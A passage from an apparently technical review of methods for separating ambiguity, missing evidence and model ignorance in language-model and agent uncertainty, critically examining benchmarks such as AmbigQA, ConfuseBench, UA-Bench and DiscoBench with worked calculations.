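| 10 Yankees | 8 Berra, 2 DiMaggio | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 10 Yankees | 10 DiMaggio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the middle row, the pooled shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, with an entropy of 1.36 bits. The answers to the team version have zero entropy and those to the player version have 0.72 bits, for an average of 0.36 bits. The remaining 1 bit comes from ambiguity, which the agent could remove by asking the user which reading they meant. Hou and colleagues suggest showing the user the clarified versions as a menu.

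The method fails in the bottom row. The right player is Yogi Berra, so the model is wrong about players every time, yet its measured uncertainty is zero. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which reuses the method, notes that measured uncertainty is zero whenever each version gets only one answer. Refusals can also hide ignorance. If the model declines every time to answer one version, Hou and colleagues drop that version from the calculation. A model that knew nothing about players would then seem perfectly certain, because the only answer left would be the Yankees.

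Small samples can also make ignorance look like ambiguity. Suppose a question is clear, the program writes ten paraphrases of it, and the model doesn't know the answer, so it guesses evenly among ten options. Ten guesses per version will almost never match that even spread exactly, so the answers will seem to depend on the wording. On average, the formula will assign about 0.7 of the roughly 3.3 bits to ambiguity. This may partly explain why, in Hou and colleagues' tests, questions that annotators considered clear still had an average ambiguity score of 0.28, against 0.67 for ambiguous ones.

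Despite these flaws, the method detected ambiguity better than the alternatives. Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA and measured how often each method scored a random ambiguous question higher than a random clear one. Guessing would give 50%. Their method, using clarifications written by GPT-4, reached 72%. The semantic entropy of the original question reached 55%, as did asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous, and varying the worked examples in the prompt reached 54%.

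Clarification's advantage doesn't come simply from collecting more answers. When Walha and colleagues repeated the comparison with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, raising the number of answers per question from 10 to 57 improved semantic entropy's score only from 53% to 55%, while clarification scored 63%. But clarification took 140 seconds per question, compared with four for semantic entropy with ten answers.

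### Readings that the clarifications miss

The method can find an ambiguity only if the clarifying model generates a clarification for it. Hou and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the generated clarifications with the dataset's own, which were written by people. The score rose from 72% to 90%. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions they had made deliberately ambiguous, it rose from 81% to 97%. These higher figures are somewhat inflated, because the same annotations supply both the clarifications and the labels that the method has to predict. Even so, incomplete clarifications seem to be the main weakness. Many of AmbigQA's ambiguities are apparent only to someone who has looked at the relevant Wikipedia pages.

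Newer models have not solved this problem. Walha and colleagues tested Hou and colleagues' method on five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and three sizes of Qwen 3, using GPT-4o to write the clarifications. The method scored between 56% and 65% on AmbigQA. The questions and prompts differed from the original study's, so these results don't prove that the method has got worse, but they leave little reason to rely on it for subtle ambiguities.

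A complete list of readings would still need the right weights. If 95% of people who ask about the World Series mean the team, the ambiguity is 0.29 bits. A program that weights the two readings equally will compute a full bit, and the agent will ask a clarifying question that 19 out of 20 users don't need. The weights are a probability forecast, so a tester could check their calibration by asking users what they meant.

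Walha and colleagues improved a different part of the method. Grouping answers forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two of them mean the same thing, so "somewhat high" and "extremely high" may count as completely different. Their spectral method instead converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and gives every pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. It arranges the similarities in a table, divides them by the number of answers, and computes the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how the answers spread out in different directions. The entropy is then

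H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

If half the answers are of one kind and half of another, and the two kinds have similarity s, the two non-zero eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give 1 bit of entropy, as before, while similar answers (s = 0.9) give 0.29 bits. The split into ambiguity and model uncertainty works as in Hou and colleagues' method.

On AmbigQA, the spectral method scored between 60% and 69%, beating the original on four of the five models by one to six points, and took only 32 seconds per question. The gains were larger on AmbigInst, where it scored 74% to 86%, compared with 67% to 72% for the original. Part of that gain may come from tuning. Many AmbigInst tasks involve sorting a list, and "Apple, Book, Pen" looks very similar to "Pen, Book, Apple" even though they are different answers. So Walha and colleagues made the similarity measure much stricter for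 this dataset, after looking at how close together the dataset's answers were. An agent facing a new type of question wouldn't know which setting to use.

### Showing the model its own answer

The earlier request to name a desert animal has several right answers but only one reading, so clarifying it doesn't help. A model that answers "camel" half the time and "lizard" the other half still seems ignorant.

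In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting to solve this problem. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the method and adapt it to computer code. The program first samples several answers and records their probabilities. It then adds each answer to the prompt, asks again, and records how the probabilities have changed. Write P(a) for the initial probability of answer a, P(b | a) for the probability of b after the model has seen a, and Q(b) for the average of P(b | a) over the first answers, weighted by P(a). The score is the mutual information between the first answer and the second:

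I = Σₐ Σ_b P(a) × P(b | a) × log₂ [P(b | a) / Q(b)]

If the model knows that both camels and lizards live in the desert, seeing "camel" in the prompt gives it no information about lizards, so its probabilities should not change. But if the model is guessing the capital of a country it knows little about, it tends to repeat a name it sees in the prompt. Correct answers to the same question are independent of each other, so any dependence between the model's answers is an error in its probabilities.

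With two possible answers, A and B, the score could come out as follows:

| Situation | Before | After seeing A | After seeing B | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that both are right | 50% A | 50% A | 50% A | 0 |
| Doesn't know, and repeats what it sees | 50% A | 90% A | 10% A | 0.53 |
| Knows that both are right, but avoids repeating itself | 50% A | 10% A | 90% A | 0.53 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 100% A | 100% A | – | 0 |

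The formula fails in the last two situations. A model may switch from camels to lizards because it treats the prompt as a request for a second example, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from ignorance. The formula also misses consistent errors, as clarification does.

A deeper difficulty is that the extra answer in iterative prompting is the model's own guess, which is no evidence at all. Johnson and colleagues also infer ignorance from a shift in probabilities, but their extra answer comes from outside the model and contains real information about the case. A model that recognised the guess as its own would keep its probabilities unchanged, however little it knew. Iterative prompting therefore detects ignorance only in models that treat their own guesses as evidence, and a model that does not could score zero without knowing any more.

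Sharma and David's results are weak. They sampled five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and asked again once for each. With GPT-3.5, the correlation between the score and the share of tests that the program passed was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones. Semantic entropy had stronger correlations, of −0.56 and −0.52. Sharma and David suggest that the score did poorly because the tasks were unambiguous, which left little to gain from separating ignorance from other sources. They also had to rescale the extremely small probabilities of long programs, which may have distorted the shifts. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which OpenAI's newest models did not provide at the time.

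In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) also give a model its own answers, but to questions other than the one being tested. Their method applies when a prompt contains labelled examples and the model has to predict the label of a new case. It invents an extra case, has the model label it, adds the result to the examples, and measures the remaining uncertainty about the original prediction. If a few imagined examples would make that prediction much more certain, the uncertainty comes from having too few examples, and if they would hardly help, it comes from noise.

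In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, the next result has an uncertainty of 1 bit before any tosses, of which 0.72 bits is noise. After one imagined toss, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and after ten it is 0.78. This average is never less than the noise, so the program searches for the imagined cases that make it smallest and uses that value as an upper limit on the noise.

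This guarantee holds only if the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's predictions and averaging over the imagined labels gives back the original prediction. Language models generally violate both conditions, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled orders and reject imagined cases that change the average prediction too much. They found that the resulting epistemic estimates helped guide exploration and spot unfamiliar inputs. But the method requires a prompt full of similar, labelled cases, which an agent investigating a single outage doesn't have.

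### Wording, knowledge and random word choice

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which is variation caused by choosing words at random. They compute all three with one formula:

U = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c), where p(c) = (total probability of the answers in group c) / (total probability of all the answers)

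A group again contains answers with the same meaning. The components differ only in how the program collects the answers:

- *Input ambiguity.* GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question. The model answers each one once, choosing the most probable word at every step.
- *Knowledge gaps.* Five copies of the model, each with a small add-on trained from a different random starting point, answer the original question.
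- *Decoding randomness.* One model answers the original question five times, choosing its words partly at random.

Taparia and colleagues measured how well each score predicted errors on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The figures are the chance that a random wrong answer scored higher than a random right one:

| Test and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
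|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 71% | 50% | 73% |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 50% | 64% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 52% | 60% | 53% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 50% | 38% |

On trivia, the scores for input ambiguity and decoding randomness helped predict errors, especially together. The models were wrong on 17% of questions when both scores were low and on 83% when both were high. On mathematics, none of the scores predicted errors well, and Gemma's answers varied more when it was right than when it was wrong.

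The components' names are misleading, though. The paraphrases keep the original question's meaning, so they also keep its ambiguity. A model could answer "the Yankees" to five wordings of the World Series question and get an ambiguity score of zero. Taparia and colleagues' own example, a question about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on 10 December 1993, has only one reading but an ambiguity score of 0.72. The score measures how sensitive the model is to wording, and that sensitivity is often a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Taparia and colleagues recommend asking the user for clarification when the score is high, but that wouldn't help with the musical question.

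The knowledge score did no better than guessing on trivia, where gaps in knowledge should matter most. The five copies share nearly all their weights and had only brief extra training, so they probably gave the same answers even when they were wrong. De Jong and colleagues' image classifiers had a similar problem when they shared pretrained weights.

Decoding randomness is also hard to separate from ignorance. Asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*, Gemma correctly answered "John Astin" when it always chose the most probable word, but sometimes said "Ted Cassidy" when it sampled words at random. Removing the randomness would make the answer consistent, but the model would still give Cassidy some probability. Taparia and colleagues found that scores based on sampling predicted errors much better than scores based on always choosing the most probable word, which suggests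 that the variation reflects real doubt.

They acknowledge that the components overlap and don't add up to a total. Their tests check only whether each score predicts errors. Testing whether the scores identify the source of uncertainty would require questions whose source is known.

### A second model that reads the disagreement

Entropy depends only on which answers match, but the text of the answers often shows why they differ. When a model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some of its answers named Arthur Meighen and added that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden and added that he served until July. The answers differed only because both men held office that year, not because the model lacked the facts.

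Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use a second model to identify why a model's answers disagree. Their program samples ten answers and continues only if their entropy is above a threshold. The second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then receives the question and all ten answers, which the prompt attributes to a fictional person called Tom. It classifies the cause as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. If knowledge is missing, the program prompts it again to name the missing fact. For example, some answers to a question about a torch were based on the assumption that a battery stores electrical energy, and the second model identified the missing fact that it stores chemical energy.

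To test the labels, Nan and colleagues added a clarification to each question and sampled ten new answers. If the labels are right, entropy should fall most for questions labelled ambiguous. They used AmbigQA and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

| Test and model | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | −37% | −28% | −24% |
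| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | −42% | −32% | −30% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | −67% | −54% | −52% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | −28% | −24% | −24% |

The order was as predicted every time, including when Llama 3 diagnosed its own answers, but the differences are small. Clarification removed between a quarter and a half of the entropy even for real gaps in knowledge, where it should do little. Some of this fall would have happened without clarification, because Nan and colleagues selected questions on which the first ten answers disagreed strongly, and a second ten would on average disagree somewhat less. The results suggest that the labels contain some information about the source, but many individual labels could be wrong.

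The missing facts had a more practical test. On physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the program searched the web for the fact that the second model had named and added a short passage about it to the question. Accuracy on the uncertain questions changed as follows:

| Model | Physics before | Physics after | Chemistry before | Chemistry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
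| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% | 43% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 72% | 37% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 50% | 71% | 52% | 57% |

GPT-4o's impressive gains don't prove that the diagnosis was right, because any relevant passage might have helped. A fair comparison would add a passage found by searching for the question itself. The samples also seem to have been small, since o1-mini's chemistry percentages fit a rise from 12 to 13 right answers out of 23.

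Nan and colleagues read 40 of the uncertain questions and found that the models still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage. Most of these errors came from faulty logic or arithmetic. On one question about acidity, the ten answers contained several different mistakes, including confusing amounts with concentrations and misusing a formula. A model that has the facts but can't complete the calculation doesn't have a knowledge gap, so a search would not help it, but a calculator or more careful reasoning could.

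### When the samples misrepresent the doubt

Nan and colleagues' program examines only questions on which the answers disagree, which assumes that an unsure model gives varied answers. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this assumption with 539 matched sets of three questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several, and one lacked the context needed to answer it. People checked and edited all of them. The researchers applied 16 common uncertainty scores to five models, including GPT-4.1.

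When a question had several right answers, the scores rose even if the model knew those answers. When the question lacked context, the scores were lower than they were for wrong answers to clear questions. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading and gave much the same answer each time.

Every score therefore became worse at picking out bad answers. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 when several answers were right, and 0.44 when clear questions were mixed with ones lacking context. Performance also declined in a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

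These results are a serious problem for any method that looks for ambiguity in answers to the original question. A program that discards questions with consistent answers will discard many of the ambiguous ones. Clarification ensembling is less vulnerable because it gives the model other readings to answer, provided that the clarifying model generates them. A separate signal of ambiguity also seems to help. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding one improved error prediction for every model, uncertainty score and dataset it tested, but learning the signal required training questions labelled for ambiguity.

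Sampling settings can also distort the results. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the word choice is, by raising each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Hou and colleagues and Walha and colleagues both used 0.5, which squares the probabilities. If the answer depends on one word, an agent that is 70% sure of a disk failure will name the disk in

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

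of its answers. The measured entropy is then 0.62 bits instead of 0.88. At the 0.7 used by Taparia and colleagues, the disk's share would be 77%.

Agreement among sampled answers can still be better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When Nan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions from Google searches, using the share of the most common answer as its confidence gave an expected calibration error of 0.140, compared with 0.455 for its stated confidence.

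Even perfect samples would not separate the three cases of the server outage, because 70% of the answers would be "the disk" in each case. The question is clear, so clarification ensembling would attribute all 0.88 bits of uncertainty to the model. Iterative prompting would give a score of zero if the agent knew that its earlier answer was only a guess.

To find the unread log in case A, the program would have to vary the evidence instead of the question. It could add "the log names the disk" to one version of the prompt and "the log names the network" to another, weight them 70% and 30%, and compare the answers. All 0.88 bits would appear as disagreement between versions, which is the expected information gain from reading the log. But the same invented log entries would also produce 0.88 bits in case B, where there is nothing left to read. The program needs information about which observations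 are available, and the agent's answers may not contain it. A second model that reads the full answers might find it if some of them mention an unread log, but Nan and colleagues tested only exam and trivia questions, which don't involve unread logs.

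## Asking the agent to name the source

An agent's prompt often shows which observations are still available. If the instructions mention a log and the history shows that the agent never opened it, the prompt contains everything the agent needs to report a missing observation. Nan and colleagues left the diagnosis to a second model, which they acknowledge was more capable than the agent. That may not be realistic in practice. It would be simpler to ask the agent why it is unsure or what would help.

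### Search, ask or think

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, built a test of this called ConfuseBench. In each of its 650 cases, a model has to choose between searching for documents, asking the user a question and reasoning step by step. The cases come from five datasets, which cover general knowledge, expert and technical questions, and requests that need software tools. Liu and colleagues created the three kinds of difficulty as follows:

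- *Limited ability.* A model receives the question and all the documents needed to answer it, and still gets it wrong.
- *Missing documents.* The model answers correctly with all the documents. The researchers then discard some of them at random and retrieve others, and the model fails.
- *Ambiguous query.* AmbigQA supplies ambiguous questions ready-made. For the other datasets, GPT-4o turns a clear question into a graph of its entities and their relations, removes or blurs parts of the graph, and turns it back into a question. The case counts if the model fails on the new question but succeeds once it gets a clarification.

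From each dataset, they then picked by hand 50 cases with missing documents, 50 ambiguous ones and 30 that exceeded the model's ability.

The labels for documents and ambiguity are unusually reliable because the researchers know that the remedy works in each case, but they know this only for the model they used to build the case. A weaker model might fail a "missing documents" case even with the documents, because its real problem is ability.

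The table gives the share of each kind that a model recognised when asked directly:

| Model | Missing documents | Ambiguous query | Limited ability | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39% | 70% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 91% | 16% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 85% | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 94% | 10% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 97% | 2% | 41% |

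A model that always chose "ambiguous" would be right 38% of the time, so most of these models did little better than that.

The models recognised so many ambiguous queries mainly because they called nearly everything ambiguous. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the search returns a document about London. The request is clear, but a model may ask whether the user means London. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the document being relevant than on the question being clear.

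Models rarely named their own limited ability as the source of uncertainty. This is more understandable, because the documents they were given contained the answer, and a model that misreads a document may have no sign of the error.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4o's reported accuracy from 49% to 57% but lowered Qwen2.5 72B's from 55% to 50%.

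### Judging the source from a follow-up question

Even the small models wrote reasonable follow-up questions, although they were bad at naming the source. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for the follow-up question first and infer the source from it:

1. The model writes a question about whatever is confusing it.
2. If the answer to this follow-up would also answer the original question, the model has merely rephrased the original. The program takes this as a sign of limited ability and has the model reason step by step.
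3. Otherwise, the program shows the model a made-up but plausible answer to the follow-up and asks for a different one.
4. If the model just repeats the made-up answer, the follow-up probably asks for a single fact, so the program searches for it. If the model offers another reasonable answer, several are possible, so the program asks the user.

The model guesses the source twice from the follow-up alone, and the program tests the answers only if the guesses differ.

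Suppose a user asks for the best yoga class in "my city". The follow-up question is "Which city?", and a model shown the answer "New York" can easily offer "London" instead, so the user has to answer. Liu and colleagues contrast this with a follow-up question that asks for yoga classes in New York, where they expect the model to repeat whatever answer it is shown. But a model that knows several studios in New York would name another one, and the program would then ask the user a question that a search could answer. Like iterative prompting, the test assumes that a model repeats an answer because it knows no other.

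The reported gains are substantial, averaging 9.5 points over the six models. But the paper also gives the share of each kind of case that the models recognised before and after the repair. Combining those shares in the benchmark's proportions of 50, 50 and 30 gives a different picture:

| Model | Reported accuracy, direct | Reported accuracy, repair | Accuracy from shares, direct | Accuracy from shares, repair |
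|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 61% | 41% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 55% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 55% | 42% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 55% | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 50% | 42% | 37% |

By this calculation, the average gain is zero. Liu and colleagues exclude cases that a model can already answer, which changes the proportions, but that seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 16-point gap. For most models, the repair mainly replaced one tendency with another. After the repair, GPT-4o recognised 62% of missing-document cases, up from 19%, but only 36% of ambiguous queries, down from 76%.

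The quality of the final answers did improve, by an average of 4.6 points on a scale of 100, and by 8.4 for GPT-4o. A follow-up question can evidently help even if the program mislabels the source of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B to write follow-ups, favoring those that led to a right answer after a real search or a simulated user's reply. With GPT-4o handling the other steps, reported accuracy rose from 54% to 61%, matching the accuracy with GPT-4o's own follow-ups.

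Liu and colleagues define the three sources by the entropy that remains when something is missing:

ability = H(answer | query, documents, clarification), for the actual model

missing documents = H(answer | query, clarification), for an ideal model

ambiguity = H(answer | query, documents), for an ideal model

For each kind of uncertainty, the amount in a follow-up question provably differs from the amount in the original question by at most −log p, where p is the probability that the model writes the ideal follow-up. This guarantee is weak. If the model writes the ideal follow-up half the time, the difference could be one bit, which is all the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

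The proof also assumes that an ideal model with every document and clarification can always determine the answer. In case B of the server outage, it could not, because the evidence fits either fault. The agent has a clear question and every available document, but 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. Under the first definition, all of this counts as limited ability, so the program would have the agent think harder, which can't help. ConfuseBench has no category for ambiguous hypotheses or noise, because every case in it has a remedy.

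### Whether newer models do better

ConfuseBench tested models from 2023 and 2024. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on UA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 3,500 answerable and unanswerable questions. The models had no tools and could either answer, say that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or say that it exceeded their abilities. The right label for an answerable question depends on the model, since saying that the question exceeds its abilities is correct only if the model can't answer it.

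Ren and colleagues score each label by F1, a measure that combines how many cases of a kind the model finds with how often its label is right. Their version, which corrects for unequal numbers of cases, simplifies to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + w)

where r is the share of cases of the right kind that get the label and w is the share of the other kind that wrongly get it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from this formula and show what an agent would score if it never answered and chose its labels blindly:

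| Model | Knowledge, question at fault | Knowledge, own limits | Mathematics, question at fault | Mathematics, own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 67% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 67% | 83% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 29% | 58% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70% | 49% | 60% | 90% |
| Always "question at fault" | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Coin toss between the labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

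Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at identifying faulty questions and worse at reporting their own limits. The first half of that conclusion seems overstated, because many models scored only a few points higher on faulty questions than a blind agent that always blames the question. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored lower than that agent on mathematics.

GPT-4o did far better here than on ConfuseBench. Its score of 81% means it recognised at least two-thirds of its failures in mathematics, compared with 20% of its ability failures on ConfuseBench. This is probably because UA-Bench's answerable mathematics problems come from olympiads and look hard, whereas the problems behind ConfuseBench's ability failures look easy. A model may be able to recognise a type of problem it is bad at without being able to detect its mistakes on ordinary problems.

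The models sometimes misidentified the source of their uncertainty, in both directions. One question asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has one answer, which the models lacked, but they often labeled the question vague. Another problem left out how much chocolate one of two workers makes. The models often introduced symbols for the missing quantities, then attributed their uncertainty to their own failure to find the values.

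Ren and colleagues also report that extended reasoning often makes models worse at naming the source. In mathematics, all five Qwen3 models had lower average scores with extended reasoning, and the largest model's score for recognising its own limits fell from 85% to zero. On knowledge questions, however, four of the five improved. The mathematics result is also hard to interpret because each model's score depends on its own failures, and a model that solves more problems is left with different and possibly more misleading ones.

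Asking for the source didn't seem to change when models abstained. On one dataset, two models declined to answer about as often as they did when the prompt offered only a general "I don't know", and accuracy stayed about the same. The extra label therefore does little harm, but it is coarse. Most of the knowledge questions require a web search, so "own limits" covers both a fact that the model could look up and a proof that it can't complete. Even if a model used the label perfectly, a user couldn't tell from it whether the model needed search access or better mathematical ability.

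### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Both benchmarks prompt the model to consider that something may be wrong. Ordinary questions don't, and models seldom raise the possibility unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models nearly always answered if they were given only the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

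Su and Cardie conclude that models know about ambiguity but don't show it, because training rewards answers that people find helpful. "Know" may be too strong, since most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Some of their apparent recognition was therefore a tendency to say yes. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear instead, and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

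Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. It didn't help them recognise ambiguous questions, although the passages could have revealed the competing answers. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages mainly as a sign that the question was answerable.

The same gap can appear within a single reply. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B identified the missing premise in its written reasoning in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but still answered 42.7% of those. Ten training updates reduced that share to 4.5%.

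Developers do ask for more than this. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the guidelines in an earlier version. They include "Express uncertainty" and a separate guideline that already covered ambiguous requests, on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model can do this without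 explaining why it is uncertain.

### Two numbers instead of one

An agent that acts over many steps can report its doubts about the request separately from its doubts about what to do next. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tests this idea in response to Kirchhof and colleagues' call to treat underspecified requests separately. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose word probabilities aren't available.

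Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for "a wallet under $40". At each step, the agent receives the goal, its history and the current web page, and replies with:

1. Its reasoning.
2. Its request uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and an explanation. The prompt defines 0 as a fully specified goal, 0.5 as a goal with at least one open choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 as a goal that lacks critical details. The agent might say 0.6, because the colour and material are open.
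3. An action, such as searching for wallets.
4. Its action confidence, from 0 to 1, that this action will bring the task closer to completion, and an explanation. It might say 0.9, since searching is an obvious first step.

If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent asks for clarification instead of taking the action, so here it would ask the user before searching. The two numbers and their explanations go into the history, where the agent can see them at later steps. If the user replies that the wallet should be black leather, the request uncertainty should fall.

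Matsnev tested the method on online shopping and on household tasks in a text-based simulation. For half of the tasks, he removed details, so that "put a mug in the cabinet" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full instruction. The comparison below is with a prompt that asks for a single confidence score. F1 here combines the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked with the share of its requests that came on such tasks:

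| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The average gain is about 0.28 on each test, and it is 0.21 over a stronger version of the single score that the agent can see in its history. But an agent that asked for clarification on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because half of the tasks need it. The two-score agents scored well below that on shopping and about the same on household tasks. F1 ignores tasks on which an agent correctly doesn't ask, so plain accuracy is fairer to them. On household tasks, they correctly decided whether to ask 68% of the time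 on average, compared with 58% for agents with a single score. On shopping, they were right 49% of the time, about the same as random guessing, compared with 32% for a single score.

GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten of the underspecified shopping tasks, and nearly three-quarters of its questions came on tasks that were fully specified. GPT-OSS 120B decided correctly whether to ask on 21% of shopping tasks. A result that far below chance suggests that something about the fully specified tasks prompted the agent to ask. Perhaps a detailed request is harder to match to a product, and the agent asks when its search finds nothing suitable.

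The gain may also be due to the prompt's wording rather than to having two numbers. All the prompts on these two tests told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, but the two-score prompt added a long warning against guessing on the user's behalf. A fair test would give the single-score agent the same warning.

Even a perfect F1 score for deciding when to ask wouldn't show that the request uncertainty is calibrated. F1 depends only on whether the agent asked, so replacing every value above 0.5 with 1 would leave it unchanged. The scale also doesn't define a probability, since 0.5 means that at least one choice is open, not that half of such requests are incomplete. To make calibration checkable, an evaluation could ask the agent for the probability that the user has an unstated preference that would change the result, and compare those probabilities with what users say.

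Action confidence does have a calibration test, and GPT-5.1 did badly on it. Its expected calibration error was between 0.24 and 0.66 across the methods and tasks, always in the direction of overconfidence. These figures compare the agent's confidence in its last action with whether the whole task succeeded. The prompts that ask for the score don't make clear that success on the whole task is the standard, and an agent can be right that its last click was sensible and still fail because of an earlier mistake. So the figures show that nobody should read the score as a chance of success, but they may exaggerate how badly the agent judges its own actions. (How to combine confidence over many steps is a separate problem.)

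The extra reporting may also make agents slightly worse at their tasks. Averaged over five sets of tasks and five models, the success rate fell from 28.6% when agents reported one score to 27.0% when they reported two. With about 2,500 runs per method, this difference could easily be due to chance. Matsnev attributes it to the agent spending its reasoning on whether the goal is clear instead of on the task. The drop was much larger on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, where the success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

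The second number separates request ambiguity from the other sources of uncertainty, but doesn't separate those sources from one another. It should be zero in all three cases of the server outage.

### Search agents that should ask

An agent with a search engine has to work out whether the fact it lacks is on the web or known only to the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) tests this with DiscoBench, 211 questions, most of them in Chinese, that each take several searches to answer. Up to three steps of each question are ambiguous, usually because a distinguishing detail has been replaced with one that several candidates share. At each turn, the agent can search, ask the user or answer. Another language model plays the user and supplies a clue when the agent asks about the ambiguity.

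Tao and colleagues ran most of the models with a neutral prompt and again with a hint that the question might be ambiguous:

| Model | Final accuracy, neutral | Final accuracy, hint | Detection F1, neutral | Detection F1, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 39% | 49% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 39% | 49% | 64% |
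| Qwen3.6 Max | 12% | 15% | 16% | 52% |
| Average of ten models | 29% | 34% | 45% | 65% |

The hint made the models much better at detecting ambiguity, so part of the problem is that they don't look for it unless told to. Their final accuracy rose much less, because a model that misses any one of three ambiguous steps in a question gets the answer wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of the unambiguous versions of the questions correctly.

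Knowing when to ask is also different from knowing what to ask. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.6 Max asked roughly one question per 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions were on target. MiniMax M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 79% of its questions were on target.

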